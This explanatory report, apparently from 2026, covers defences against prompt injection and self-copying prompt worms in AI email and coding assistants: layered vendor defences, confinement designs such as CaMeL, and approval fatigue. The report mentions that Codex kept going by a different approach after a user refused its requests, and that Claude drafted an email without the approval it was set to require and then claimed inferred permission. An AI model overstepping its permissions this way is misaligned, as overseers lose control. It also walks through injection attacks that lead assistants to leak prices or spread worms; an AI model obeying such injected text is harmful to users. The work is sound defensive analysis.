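| Company | What it explains | What it supports with figures | What it asserts |
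|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its training methods, its rule for links and the limits of Lockdown Mode | Attack results for successive models | Most real attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of fail because the model refuses |
| Gavish, for Google | How an attack moves from discovery to retraining | A 75% boost to the generation of synthetic data | Training has reduced the success of attacks on Gemini |
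| Microsoft | The memory campaign and how to search for it | The number of prompts and companies in that campaign | Filtering, separation of content and memory controls protect Copilot |

OpenAI has published the most, but its internal injection tests use GPT-Red, and it trained Astra with the same approach. A high score may therefore partly reflect Astra's training on similar attacks. Gray Swan, an outside company, provided a better check using 1,810 attacks from its own contests. Astra did much better than its predecessor, although the estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding in 15 attempts was still 8.5%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) adds that success rates in such tests are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

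Google's 75% measures how productive its process is, so customers cannot infer from it how safe Gemini is. The results of the before-and-after tests would show this, but Gavish does not give them. Microsoft describes each of Copilot's safeguards in only a line. It also says that in multiple cases people could no longer reproduce behaviours reported earlier. Måløy's first prompt also stopped working until he reworded it.

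### One email, layer by layer

Suppose the purchasing manager's assistant has every layer described so far and receives the attacker's enquiry about an order, with its request for supplier prices. The spam filter checks the message first and will probably let it through, since it is a plausible business email with no dangerous attachment.

When the manager asks the assistant to deal with her morning's mail, the classifier examines the message. If it flags the attacker's request as an injection, the software leaves the message out and the attack ends. The attacker's best chance is to make the request sound like part of the enquiry, perhaps by mentioning a price review the manager supposedly agreed to.

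If the message passes, the software marks it as outside text and adds it to the context with some older messages, including one that contains the prices. The model's training should now make it treat the request as coming from a stranger with no authority over the assistant. It might tell the manager that the sender is asking for confidential prices, which would be the best outcome because she would learn about the attempt.

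If the model obeys instead, it writes a reply that contains the prices. The protections for links and images don't apply, because the prices are plain text in the email. The software can still stop the reply if an administrator has disabled sending or if the manager has to approve it. For Lockdown Mode, OpenAI advises administrators against letting even trusted apps take actions whose results an attacker might see, and a reply to a stranger is one.

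Once the reply has been sent, the attacker has the manager's prices and only monitoring is left. Monitoring may help the company find out what happened, and the vendor can add the email to its training data, which benefits other customers.

The code-based layers are the most reliable, but they protect best against actions the assistant does not need to take. An email assistant can work without loading pictures from unknown sites, but it has to reply to email, just as Copilot for Word has to produce documents.

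### Copies of the instruction

If the passage also tells the assistant to copy it into the reply, most of the layers work against that instruction as they do against any other. A classifier that removes the email prevents both the theft and the copying, as does a model that ignores the whole passage. The vendors can reasonably claim that their general defences also protect against prompt worms. Google clearly knows about the problem, since it names Nassi and Cohen, two of the researchers behind Morris II, among the people who help test its products.

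None of the three companies describes a layer meant to stop a model from copying an injected prompt into its output. The closest is Android Developers' advice to treat a model's output as untrusted and check it for unexpected commands before the app uses it. An email product could compare each outgoing reply with the messages in the context and hold back any reply that repeats a long passage addressed to an assistant. This would catch exact copies. However, people often quote each other's emails, so the check would need to recognise instructions, and it might miss a passage that the model reworded.

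In one OpenAI evaluation, an agent with a browsing task can reach a simulated message board, where planted messages encourage it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. This is encouraging, because a prompt worm spreads only if the next agent obeys it. But the test does not measure whether an agent passes the instructions on, and OpenAI says that none of its measurements cover messages between agents working for the same user in the same Codex session.

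Imperfect layers could still stop an outbreak. Suppose an infected email reaches five other assistants, and each has a one-in-ten chance of obeying the injected passage and copying it. The reproduction number is then 0.5, and the worm dies out. But a passage that has already worked once is more likely than an average attack to work again, especially if the five assistants are the same product with the same layers. If the chance is one in three, the reproduction number is about 1.7 and the outbreak grows.

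A worm also changes the argument about attackers' effort, because the thief who needs three weeks to write a working email has to do that only once, and the victims' assistants then send the copies. But many copies of the same passage are easier to notice than a single email, and a provider that handles mail for thousands of companies is well placed to notice them. Google's policy engine could remove a known passage everywhere without waiting for a new model. That would work well if the worm copies itself exactly, but poorly if its wording changes.

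### When the layers fail together

Layers multiply their protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a classifier, the marking and the model's training would each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures were unrelated, one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. But the attacks that get past the classifier are likely to be subtle, and if the other two layers each stop only half of those, one attack in 40 gets through.

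The three layers will probably fail on some of the same attacks, because they all depend on a language model's reading of the same passage. A request that sounds like normal office business may get past each of them. Google also uses the same catalogue to train its classifiers, adjust other defences and harden Gemini, so all of these could be weak against a kind of attack that is missing from the catalogue.

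Damianakis and Psounis provide some evidence that such gaps exist. They sort injections by how the text persuades or misleads the model, for example by imitating a more trusted source or by giving a reason to comply. An attacker can change the topic and most of the wording and still use the same method. They compared public test collections with a contest in which entrants adapted their attacks on an email assistant, and found that the entrants favoured methods that the collections underrepresent. A defence trained mainly on those collections would have been trained least on the attacks that people chose. They also warn that a search which makes small changes to known attacks produces only similar ones, which could be a problem for Google's generated variants.

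The vendors' best reply is that some layers do not read the injected passage at all. OpenAI's rule for links gives the same result whether the attacker used flattery, a forged system message or an invented compliance procedure, so wording that deceives both the classifier and the model does not help the attacker get past it.

They can also look for joint failures before attackers do. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker for Atlas found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports, so automated search can find more than variants of old attacks. Google tests whole products with one defence on and off, which is a sound way to measure what that defence adds to the others. If the layers mostly fail together, turning one off will make little difference. Publishing the results of such tests would do more to settle the objection than describing the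 layers again.

The reply is weaker for the manager's assistant, because the dangerous action and the useful one are both sending an email. OpenAI suggests asking what controls a company would place on a human employee in the same position. Its example is a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The company expects customers to lie to the worker, so its software caps the amount. A comparable rule might prevent the assistant from sending anything from the supplier files outside the company, however convincing the request.

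## The view that models stay deceivable and their powers must be limited

A rule that keeps the supplier files inside the company works even if a stranger's email completely deceives the assistant. Some practitioners want to design the whole product that way. They assume an injection will eventually succeed and ask what the attacker could do next. They include David C at the National Cyber Security Centre, Simon Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, a team at Meta, and researchers who have built experimental agents on this principle.

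Vendors who favour layered defences also restrict what their agents can do, but the two sides disagree about which safeguards a product's safety should depend on. Those who think models will stay deceivable consider training and filters useful extras, and think a product should still be safe if they all fail.

### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases already distinguish instructions from data, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. David C also points to some ARM processors, which tag memory with its purpose. Language models make no such distinction, so he argues that marking outside text, training a model to rank its sources and filtering for attacks can make attacks less likely to succeed but can't create a boundary between instructions and data.

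Even a real boundary might not be enough, because an email can mislead an assistant about its situation without containing a command to separate out. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) found that injection classifiers scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on attacks that manipulate context this way, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Filters with much better scores don't satisfy this group either. Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that sellers of filters often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which is "very much a failing grade" in web security. If each email has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 different ones has about a 64% chance that at least one works.

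David C therefore tells designers to judge an agent by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. For the purchasing manager's assistant, that means the worst an attacker could do by searching her mailbox and sending mail in her name. Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, recommends the same habit and calls it "Assume Breach". He also thinks better models bring their own danger, because users who see a model resist more attacks relax and start to rely on it to enforce limits that nothing else enforces.

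David C fears a wave of attacks like those using SQL injection if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites but few of those sites had protection. It took a decade of breaches to change the defaults.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

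Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three powers that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule that an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections. A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty context.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
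|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | Processing untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Private data | Sensitive systems or private data |
| Action | Communicating externally in a way that could steal data | Changing state or communicating externally |
| Harm it addresses | Theft of private data | Theft, unwanted actions and disruption |
| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | A person, or another reliable check, must supervise |

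The trifecta does not cover a hijacked agent that deletes files or approves a payment, because the agent steals no data. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed Meta's rule for including such cases. The rule also covers the Copilot for Word worm, which altered the figures in a report without taking any data out, because writing the report counts as changing state.

Willison then objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", although an agent that reads hostile text and can act on it may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can act only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sealed test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

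The rule holds up with this reply, but it depends heavily on what the company considers sensitive. A company that thinks only of its files might remove only the assistant's access to them, even though the assistant can still write to anyone from the manager's real account.

David C quotes a simpler principle from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to those of that party. While reading a stranger's email, the manager's assistant could do only what the stranger could, which is roughly to write to the manager and look at the public catalogue. Meta's rule would still let it search her mailbox then, provided it could not send anything. The simpler principle is weaker against a prompt worm inside the company, because the worm's messages carry a colleague's privileges.

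### The email assistant with one power removed

The purchasing manager's assistant can read outside mail, see her private files and send messages, so it has all three powers. Meta analyzes a similar assistant by taking away one power at a time.

Without outside mail, the assistant handles only messages from senders the company trusts. The stranger's request for supplier prices never reaches the model, so that attack fails. But the manager has to deal with every new supplier herself, and finding new suppliers may be a large part of her job. The company also remains exposed if a trusted sender is compromised, for example when a prompt worm takes over a regular supplier's assistant and sends infected messages from the supplier's address.

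Without access to private files and old messages, the assistant can still answer anyone's enquiry from the public catalogue, but it can't say where an order is or what the manager agreed last month. An attacker can't steal the price list through it because it can't read the list. Stopping the injected text from being copied is harder, since the text is in the email the assistant has just read and repeating it takes no private data. A prompt worm needs only an assistant that can read untrusted text and write to another assistant. The worm would still lose most of its routes. An assistant that sees one message at a time can't copy text from an old message into a later reply to somebody else, so the worm could reach only the sender and any addresses in the message itself.

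If the assistant cannot send messages, it can still read everything and draft replies, but the manager has to send them herself, so none go out overnight. Stolen prices can no longer get out unless she sends them, and a worm cannot spread while she is asleep. She may still send an infected draft without noticing. Meta's version also allows automatic messages to trusted recipients, which would let a worm spread among them.

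Developers who remove this power have to find every way data can leave the product. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, whose agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could contain images from an outside server, so opening one could leak data to an attacker, even though it was sent only to the user, who already had access to everything in it.

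Restricting the outgoing channels is still usually the best option. Willison considers them by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the product much less useful. An agent's powers can also change partway through a job. In Meta's example, the agent first uses the internet without access to anything private, then permanently gives up communication before it opens internal systems. The manager's assistant could research a new supplier online this way, then compare its findings with the price files.

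None of these changes prevents a wrong answer. A supplier's email might lead the assistant to tell the manager that a high price is normal, and Meta says its rule does not protect against such misinformation.

### How CaMeL works

Removing a power entirely is a blunt method, because the manager wants her assistant to read a supplier's email, look up an order and reply. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets the agent keep all three powers but prevents outside text from determining how the agent uses them.

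Suppose the manager asks the assistant to answer the latest email from Northgate, a supplier, with the delivery date of the order it mentions. One model, the planner, sees only her request. Before any model reads the email, the planner writes a short program along these lines:

```
m = latest_email("Northgate")
n = quarantined_model("find the order number", m)
d = delivery_date(n)
send_email(contact("Northgate"), d)
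```

Ordinary software then runs the program. It stores the email in the variable m, and the planner never receives its contents. The second line passes the email to a separate, quarantined model, which can process text but has no tools. That model returns an order number, and the third line uses it to look up the date. If the email also contains a request for the price list, the quarantined model may well be deceived. But the program has no line that opens the price list, and the quarantined model can't add one.

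What it can do is return a false value. An attacker might get it to give the number of another supplier's order, and the program would then look up the wrong date. Designs like CaMeL deal with this by attaching labels to data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the rule for data z that comes from x and y:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Here ℓ is the label, and ⊔ means the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Trust has two labels, trusted and untrusted, so anything that comes partly from untrusted text counts as untrusted. A secrecy label lists who may read the data, and the combined label keeps only the people on both lists. If Northgate and the company's staff may read an order record, but only the staff may read the price list, then only the staff may read a message that draws on both.

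Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. Kolluri and colleagues describe two basic policies. One permits an action if the decision to take it came from a trusted context, such as the manager's own request. The other permits sending data if every recipient is allowed to read it. Under the second policy, the software would either block sending Northgate the date of another supplier's order or ask the manager first. In their experiments, a tool that sends data needs to satisfy only one of the policies, which lets a user share something private on purpose. A cautious company could always require the second.

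In FIDES, a related design from Microsoft, the planner chooses one step at a time. It may open a variable and read the untrusted text inside, but its context then counts as untrusted, which restricts what it can do afterwards. An agent built this way can handle tasks where it must read something before deciding what to do next, whereas CaMeL's planner cannot revise its program based on what a tool returns.

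### Simpler designs, and whether they stop copying

CaMeL is an example of one of the six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). The patterns share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

The strictest design is the action-selector. The model only translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions, and it never sees the results, so it cannot react to them. A customer-service bot of this type could send a customer a link to her last order or to the page for changing her password.

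The map-reduce pattern is for jobs that involve many documents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model with no tools reads each file and may answer only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file into the batch, as they could by writing a fake invoice, but the file can't make the agent fetch other files.

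In plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to his boss, the plan is to read the calendar and send one email to the boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a second email, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it can change the body of the first one in any way.

A self-replicating prompt can spread through that gap. The injected passage can't trigger a new message, but it can travel in one the user wanted. CaMeL has the same weakness whenever its program asks the quarantined model to write the text of a reply. The reply will be correctly labeled as untrusted, but the policy on outgoing data checks only who may read the text, not how it affects the next assistant. A company could block all outgoing text that came from outside mail, but that would also block most useful replies. The Copilot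 for Word worm would get through too, since the user asked for the report that carries it.

Answers in a fixed form are much safer. Northgate receives only a date, which cannot contain instructions to Northgate's assistant. The yes-or-no answers in the invoice example cannot contain instructions either, although an infected file would still spread if the agent attached it to the email.

Even where copying remains possible, these designs should slow a prompt worm down. If the next assistant also uses CaMeL, the passage cannot make it send anything on its own, and can spread only when a user asks for a reply or a summary that draws on the infected message. How far the worm spreads then depends on what people ask for, and its reproduction number could easily fall below 1. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set a higher standard in principle, that an agent's outputs should not manipulate later agents,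 but plan-then-execute does not meet it.

### What the limits cost

Confined agents complete fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues, citing the CaMeL and FIDES papers together, put the loss at up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. But they think the comparison is unfair. The tests counted a task as a failure if the confined agent needed a person's permission to finish it, while the undefended agent could act without permission. Real products often ask for permission. GitHub Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, reads on its own but asks the user to approve other actions.

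Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the tasks that each agent finished without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of the tasks, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1% because it plans its work to avoid breaking the policies. On this measure, confinement gives an agent more freedom, since the software needs to ask for approval only when it cannot establish that an action is safe.

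Prudentia can also have the user vouch for a document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of each job. This saves time, but if the user misses a hostile line, the agent will treat that line as trusted. The researchers found that no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but they also assumed that a person would notice and stop a harmful action.

The losses are larger for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) gave such agents a planner that never sees the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for AgentDojo. The design kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded, but 28% when only the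 first attempt counted.

Confinement also costs money and takes work. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and their version of FIDES almost 30 times as many. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) found that isolation in its web-browsing design roughly doubled the cost of a task. Somebody has to decide what each agent may release, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that this means writing a policy for every task.

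### Agents that nobody can plan for

Critics of confinement can argue that companies want agents mainly for work that nobody can plan in advance. *PlanGuard* (2026), which describes a defence using an isolated planner, gives the example of a user who tells her agent to pay the bill in an email. The planner can confirm that she wants to pay something, but it cannot check the amount or the account number, because those are in the email, which it is not allowed to read. A request to follow whatever instructions are in the email is worse, because the plan itself is then in the untrusted text. Programming agents constantly face a milder form of this problem when they read an error message and decide what to try next.

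Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on the current kind of language model. They propose building narrower agents instead, and apply their design patterns to ten applications, including an email and calendar assistant, a booking assistant and a tool for screening job applicants. The purchasing manager only needs an assistant that can answer suppliers, and a developer can list most of the steps that this takes.

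Foerster and colleagues add that many jobs are more predictable than they look. Nearly every task in a web browser involves the same routines, such as closing a cookie notice or recovering from a failed click, and a planner can prepare for them without seeing the page. In their tests, the planner's quality mattered far more than that of the model that read the screen, so they expect the losses to shrink as models improve. But even with a fixed plan, a deceptive page can make the screen-reading model report something false, and the agent then follows whichever branch of the plan suits the attacker. The two additional checks they tested did not reliably prevent this.

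Another option gives up the guarantee but keeps most of the separation. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores the untrusted material and passes only short hints to a second agent, which can act. The second agent can so change its plans as it learns more. In tests that included programming tasks, the design kept much of the original agent's usefulness and made attacks succeed far less often. Developers can adjust the balance between usefulness and security by allowing longer or shorter hints, and short ones would leave little room for a passage that tries to copy itself. The paper acknowledges that a stronger attack might defeat the design.

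These replies are convincing for routine office work. They are weaker for an agent with a vague goal and a week to pursue it, because the developer still has to choose between guaranteeing security and letting the agent do a wider range of jobs.

### Which products have adopted these designs

By late 2026 several products had adopted parts of this approach, mostly by restricting what data can be sent out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is the clearest case. Willison approves of it because ordinary code enforces the limits, so an attacker can't persuade a model to lift them. He also notes that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. The logged-out mode in Atlas instead limits what the agent can access.

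In its chat product, Anthropic lets Claude open only web addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned. Claude could previously also follow links on pages it had already opened, but Anthropic removed that exception after a researcher, Ayush Paul, used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. In 2025, Salesforce similarly stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted sites after researchers used such a link to steal sales contacts.

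These measures are mainly defences against data theft, and none of them would stop a prompt worm like the one in Word.

Google and Microsoft have published the code for two of the fuller designs, CaMeL and FIDES, so developers can use them, but it is unclear whether any widely used product runs such a design. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns customers that a valid login does not establish which actions an agent may take, and it tells security teams to keep agents' tasks within permitted bounds.

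Anthropic has taken a different direction with Claude Code, its programming agent. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default on most plans, so software screens the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve them. Anthropic reports that no injection succeeded against its newest models in a test it commissioned from an outside company. If independent tests confirm that result, the case for confining programming agents will be harder to make. Willison says he would like to believe it, but he doubts that any screening could catch a malicious software package that the agent has an ordinary reason to install. For now he is working on ways to run agents without access to anything an attacker could misuse.

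## The view that ordinary security practice and human approval are enough

Only a vendor can redesign an agent so that outside text cannot steer it. The company that buys the agent has a security team with established routines and, in most products, a step where someone approves or refuses the agent's next action. Some security chiefs think that doing these ordinary things well is enough to handle attacks that use AI, without a new kind of defence.

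### The case for boring controls

TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* quotes three security executives who answered questions in June 2026 about the AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues had built at the University of Toronto: Mike Wilkes, chief information security officer of Aikido Security; Trevor Horwitz, chief information security officer of TrustNet; and Martin Reynolds, a field chief technology officer at Harness. Horwitz said that AI worms are not a new category of risk. Wilkes assumed that attackers were already building similar tools, but he saw no reason to panic and said that "all the boring controls remain the path to mitigation".

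They reason that the worm gets in through known flaws, weak passwords and badly configured machines. Fixing a known flaw keeps out human intruders, conventional worms and AI-driven ones, so the money is well spent whichever attack comes. Wilkes warned companies not to buy products advertised as protection against AI malware. Horwitz expects attackers to use AI first to speed up parts of familiar attacks, such as phishing and the abuse of stolen logins, and the same controls apply to those.

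Horwitz also thinks that worms spread more easily in a laboratory than they would in real networks, which are "messy", with inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools that get in the way. Wilkes worries about the same mess, because large companies leave known weaknesses open in forgotten devices and exceptions to the rules. Both could be right, since mess can hinder a worm and also give it more to exploit, but neither offered any measurements.

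All three speakers work for companies that sell security products or services, though their advice to patch machines and remove default passwords does little to promote anything new. A bigger limitation is that they were answering a question about an AI-driven worm, so applying their answers to prompt worms goes beyond what they said.

There is still a good case for relying on ordinary security practice. An email assistant is one more account on the company's systems, and security teams know how to restrict accounts. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that confirmed attacks on working agents are still few, so a security team with a hundred unpatched servers might reasonably patch them before studying prompt injection.

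### Which controls also stop a prompt worm

A prompt worm is ordinary text that moves through channels the company has deliberately opened, so some of the controls that TechTarget lists do not apply to it.

| Control | Effect on an AI-driven worm | Effect on a prompt worm |
|---|---|---|
| Fast patching | Closes the flaws it exploits | Little, because it needs no such flaw |
| Removing default passwords | Closes an easy way in | None, because the assistant has a valid login |
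| Dividing the network into segments | Limits the machines it can reach | Little, because email and shared files cross segments by design |
| Watching for unusual use of graphics processors | May reveal a machine running the worm's model | None, because the victim's own assistant does the work |
| Central logging and detection of odd behaviour | Can reveal break-ins | Useful if the logs include what the assistant read and wrote |
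| Least privilege, meaning each account gets only the access it needs | Limits what a captured account can do | Limits what the assistant can read and whom it can write to |
| Limiting trust between machines | Makes it harder to move on from a captured machine | Useful if it extends to messages written by other assistants |

Even if the purchasing manager's company has patched every machine and divided its network perfectly, neither the stranger's email nor the assistant's reply looks like a break-in.

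Two other items on the list help somewhat. Wilkes advises companies to harden the servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and calls these servers "breach gateways". The list also includes canary credentials, which are fake logins that raise an alarm when used. A fake price list could work similarly, because any outgoing message that quoted it would expose a hijacked assistant, but it would not expose a worm that copied only itself.

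Least privilege is the most useful ordinary control, and it resembles what David C and Meta recommend. But a company normally sets an account's permissions once, according to the job. The manager's assistant needs the supplier files and outgoing mail for its job, so it would keep access to both while reading a stranger's email. Under Meta's rule, the assistant's permissions depend on what it has read in that session, which a conventional list of permissions can't record.

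### Why most products ask a person

If the assistant keeps both permissions, someone or something has to judge each email. Most agent products leave at least part of that judgement to the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. Sixteen let people set the agent's scope, such as the folders and networks it can reach. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent is working, and 14 accept written policies. None lets users label data as trusted or untrusted, although eight of the academic papers in the survey propose it. Such a label would help an approver by showing that the idea of sending the price list came from a stranger's email.

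The survey covers systems available up to April 2026. Wang and colleagues chose widely used agents for programming, operating computers and company work, not a random sample, and took the details from public documents. Their tables list mostly programming agents and toolkits for building agents, and no mailbox assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. The survey counts a system as having human approval if it offers the feature at all, so the figure of 15 does not show how many users leave it switched on.

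Approval also works differently from product to product. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission setting. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings that they could find, and it opened Gmail without asking. Claude, when set to "Needs approval", once created an email draft without asking and then claimed to have inferred permission from the request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

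Wang and colleagues argue that human judgement is still a more reliable foundation than a second model that checks the first. A user's request rarely contains enough information to settle whether an action is acceptable. If the stranger's email claims that the manager agreed to a price review, she knows whether that is true, but a checking model can only guess. The injection that deceived the agent may also deceive the checking model. By contrast, a rule that lets an agent read only one folder expresses the user's wishes directly, and ordinary code can enforce it.

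They add that 21 systems built by different companies have all kept people involved, and treat this as large-scale validation. This is the weakest part of their argument, because an approval prompt is easy to build and shifts some responsibility to the customer, so vendors would have reasons to include one even if it stopped few attacks. The industry has also changed since the survey, and the survey's claim that no deployed system relies on a model alone to judge safety was already open to question in April, because Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) had introduced a preview of its automated screening on 24 March.

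The argument about knowledge is much stronger, because however much models improve, they will have no access to what the manager agreed to on the telephone. But her knowledge protects the company only if she reads the request and understands what it would do. Wang and colleagues accept this. They think human participation is necessary, but that its present form is broken and reduces users to "OK-button machines".

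The alternatives to approval also have weaknesses. Many written policies are instructions in plain language, such as the CLAUDE.md file that programmers write for Claude Code. The model that reads the attacker's text also has to enforce the policy, so it may follow an injection that contradicts the policy. Scope limits are more reliable when the operating system enforces them, because they still apply after an attacker has deceived the model. However, users tend to widen these limits by clicking "always allow", and only two of the systems surveyed have a way to narrow them again.

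### What practitioners approve and why

Programmers should be better at judging these requests than most people. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, mostly for programming, and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Almost half of the interviewees said they understood the agent's behaviour only partly or not at all. They could follow its output and file changes, but not how it decided what to do or when to ask. Survey respondents were more confident, with 73% claiming full understanding, but 62.6% said they sometimes doubted that agents were doing what the agents said they were doing.

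When an approval request appeared, 47.7% of respondents said they read it carefully, 33.6% skimmed it, and 20.6% approved it by default. Some looked only at the name of the file or the command. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped paying attention because the requests were so similar, and another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

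They had sensible rules for deciding which requests to check more carefully. About three-quarters did so when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Two-thirds were less likely to approve something that did not fit the task. In addition, 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a machine.

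These rules would stop many crude injections. If an agent fixing a web page suddenly asks to delete a folder or read a password file, the request is both dangerous and out of place. A prompt worm can spread without either sign. It enters when the assistant reads a document, and 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. The assistant then copies it into a reply or report that the user asked for, so the action fits the task. In the Copilot for Word attack, an approver checking whether Copilot should be writing the report would have correctly concluded that it should.

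Refusing a request may not prevent the rejected action either. One interviewee turned down several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users reject a whole approach as well as a single step.

The study's limits probably make approval look better than it is. Participants reported their own habits, and few people like to admit carelessness about security. They were also volunteers from professional contacts and online communities, who may have stronger opinions about permissions than other programmers. And 58.9% would never let an agent see their email or other personal information, while a purchasing manager with an email assistant has already given it that access.

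### Approval fatigue in numbers

Records of what users click don't rely on self-report. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

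In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding project in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

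Anthropic had an interest in these results because it was about to replace manual approval with auto mode. The testers had no project or data to lose, which may have made them less careful than an engineer working on a live system. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, and the low stakes alone would not explain it.

People did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

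The participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18, and more than a third should have been refused. Even so, 12 of 34 people let the agent read private messages it did not need to read. The experiment did not include prompt injection, and an attacker writing a hostile email would probably try harder to make the request look necessary.

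The load on a real user is heavier. Anthropic says Claude Code's prompts require users to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each request. Suppose the purchasing manager gets 120 requests a day and averages the same time on each, for a total of 16 minutes. If reading a request properly takes 30 seconds, reading all 120 would take an hour. If clicking one away takes three seconds, she can read only about 22 in her 16 minutes and has to click away the rest.

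The chance that she stops a hostile action is then

P = a × r × d

where a is the chance that the software asks her about the action, r is the share of requests she reads, and d is the chance that she recognises the danger when she reads it. If the software asks about everything and she recognises four dangers in five, P = 1 × 0.185 × 0.8, or about 15%. This assumes that she picks the requests to read at random. She would do better if hostile ones stood out, and worse if they looked like all the others.

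A safeguard that stops 15% of infected replies would lower a prompt worm's reproduction number from 1.7 to about 1.4, so the outbreak would keep growing. If the user read every approval request, the number would fall to about 0.3 and the worm would die out. This calculation assumes that she can see the worm's text. If the worm formats the text so that the mail program does not display it, her chance of catching it is close to zero, however carefully she reads.

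Many users deal with the load of approval prompts by turning some or all of them off. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

### Fewer and better prompts

Wang and colleagues reply that badly designed approval should be improved. They cite browser warnings about insecure connections, which most users once ignored. More people heeded the warnings after researchers simplified the wording, showed them less often and made the safe choice automatic. An agent could likewise carry out harmless actions without asking and request approval only for risky ones.

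If the manager gets ten requests a day, she can read them all properly in five minutes, so r in the formula rises to 1. The new arrangement is better than the old one as long as the software picks out more than 18.5% of hostile actions, since 18.5% is the share of requests she used to read. If it picked out half of the hostile actions, P would be 40%.

Some systems already ask for approval selectively. RTBAS, an experimental system that Wang and colleagues describe, asks only when it classifies an action as risky. In tests, it prevented every targeted attack and made the agent only 2% less useful, but none of the 21 products had adopted it. Sandboxes, which confine an agent to a restricted part of the computer, have been adopted more widely. Anthropic reported that letting Claude Code run commands freely inside one reduced approval prompts by 84%.

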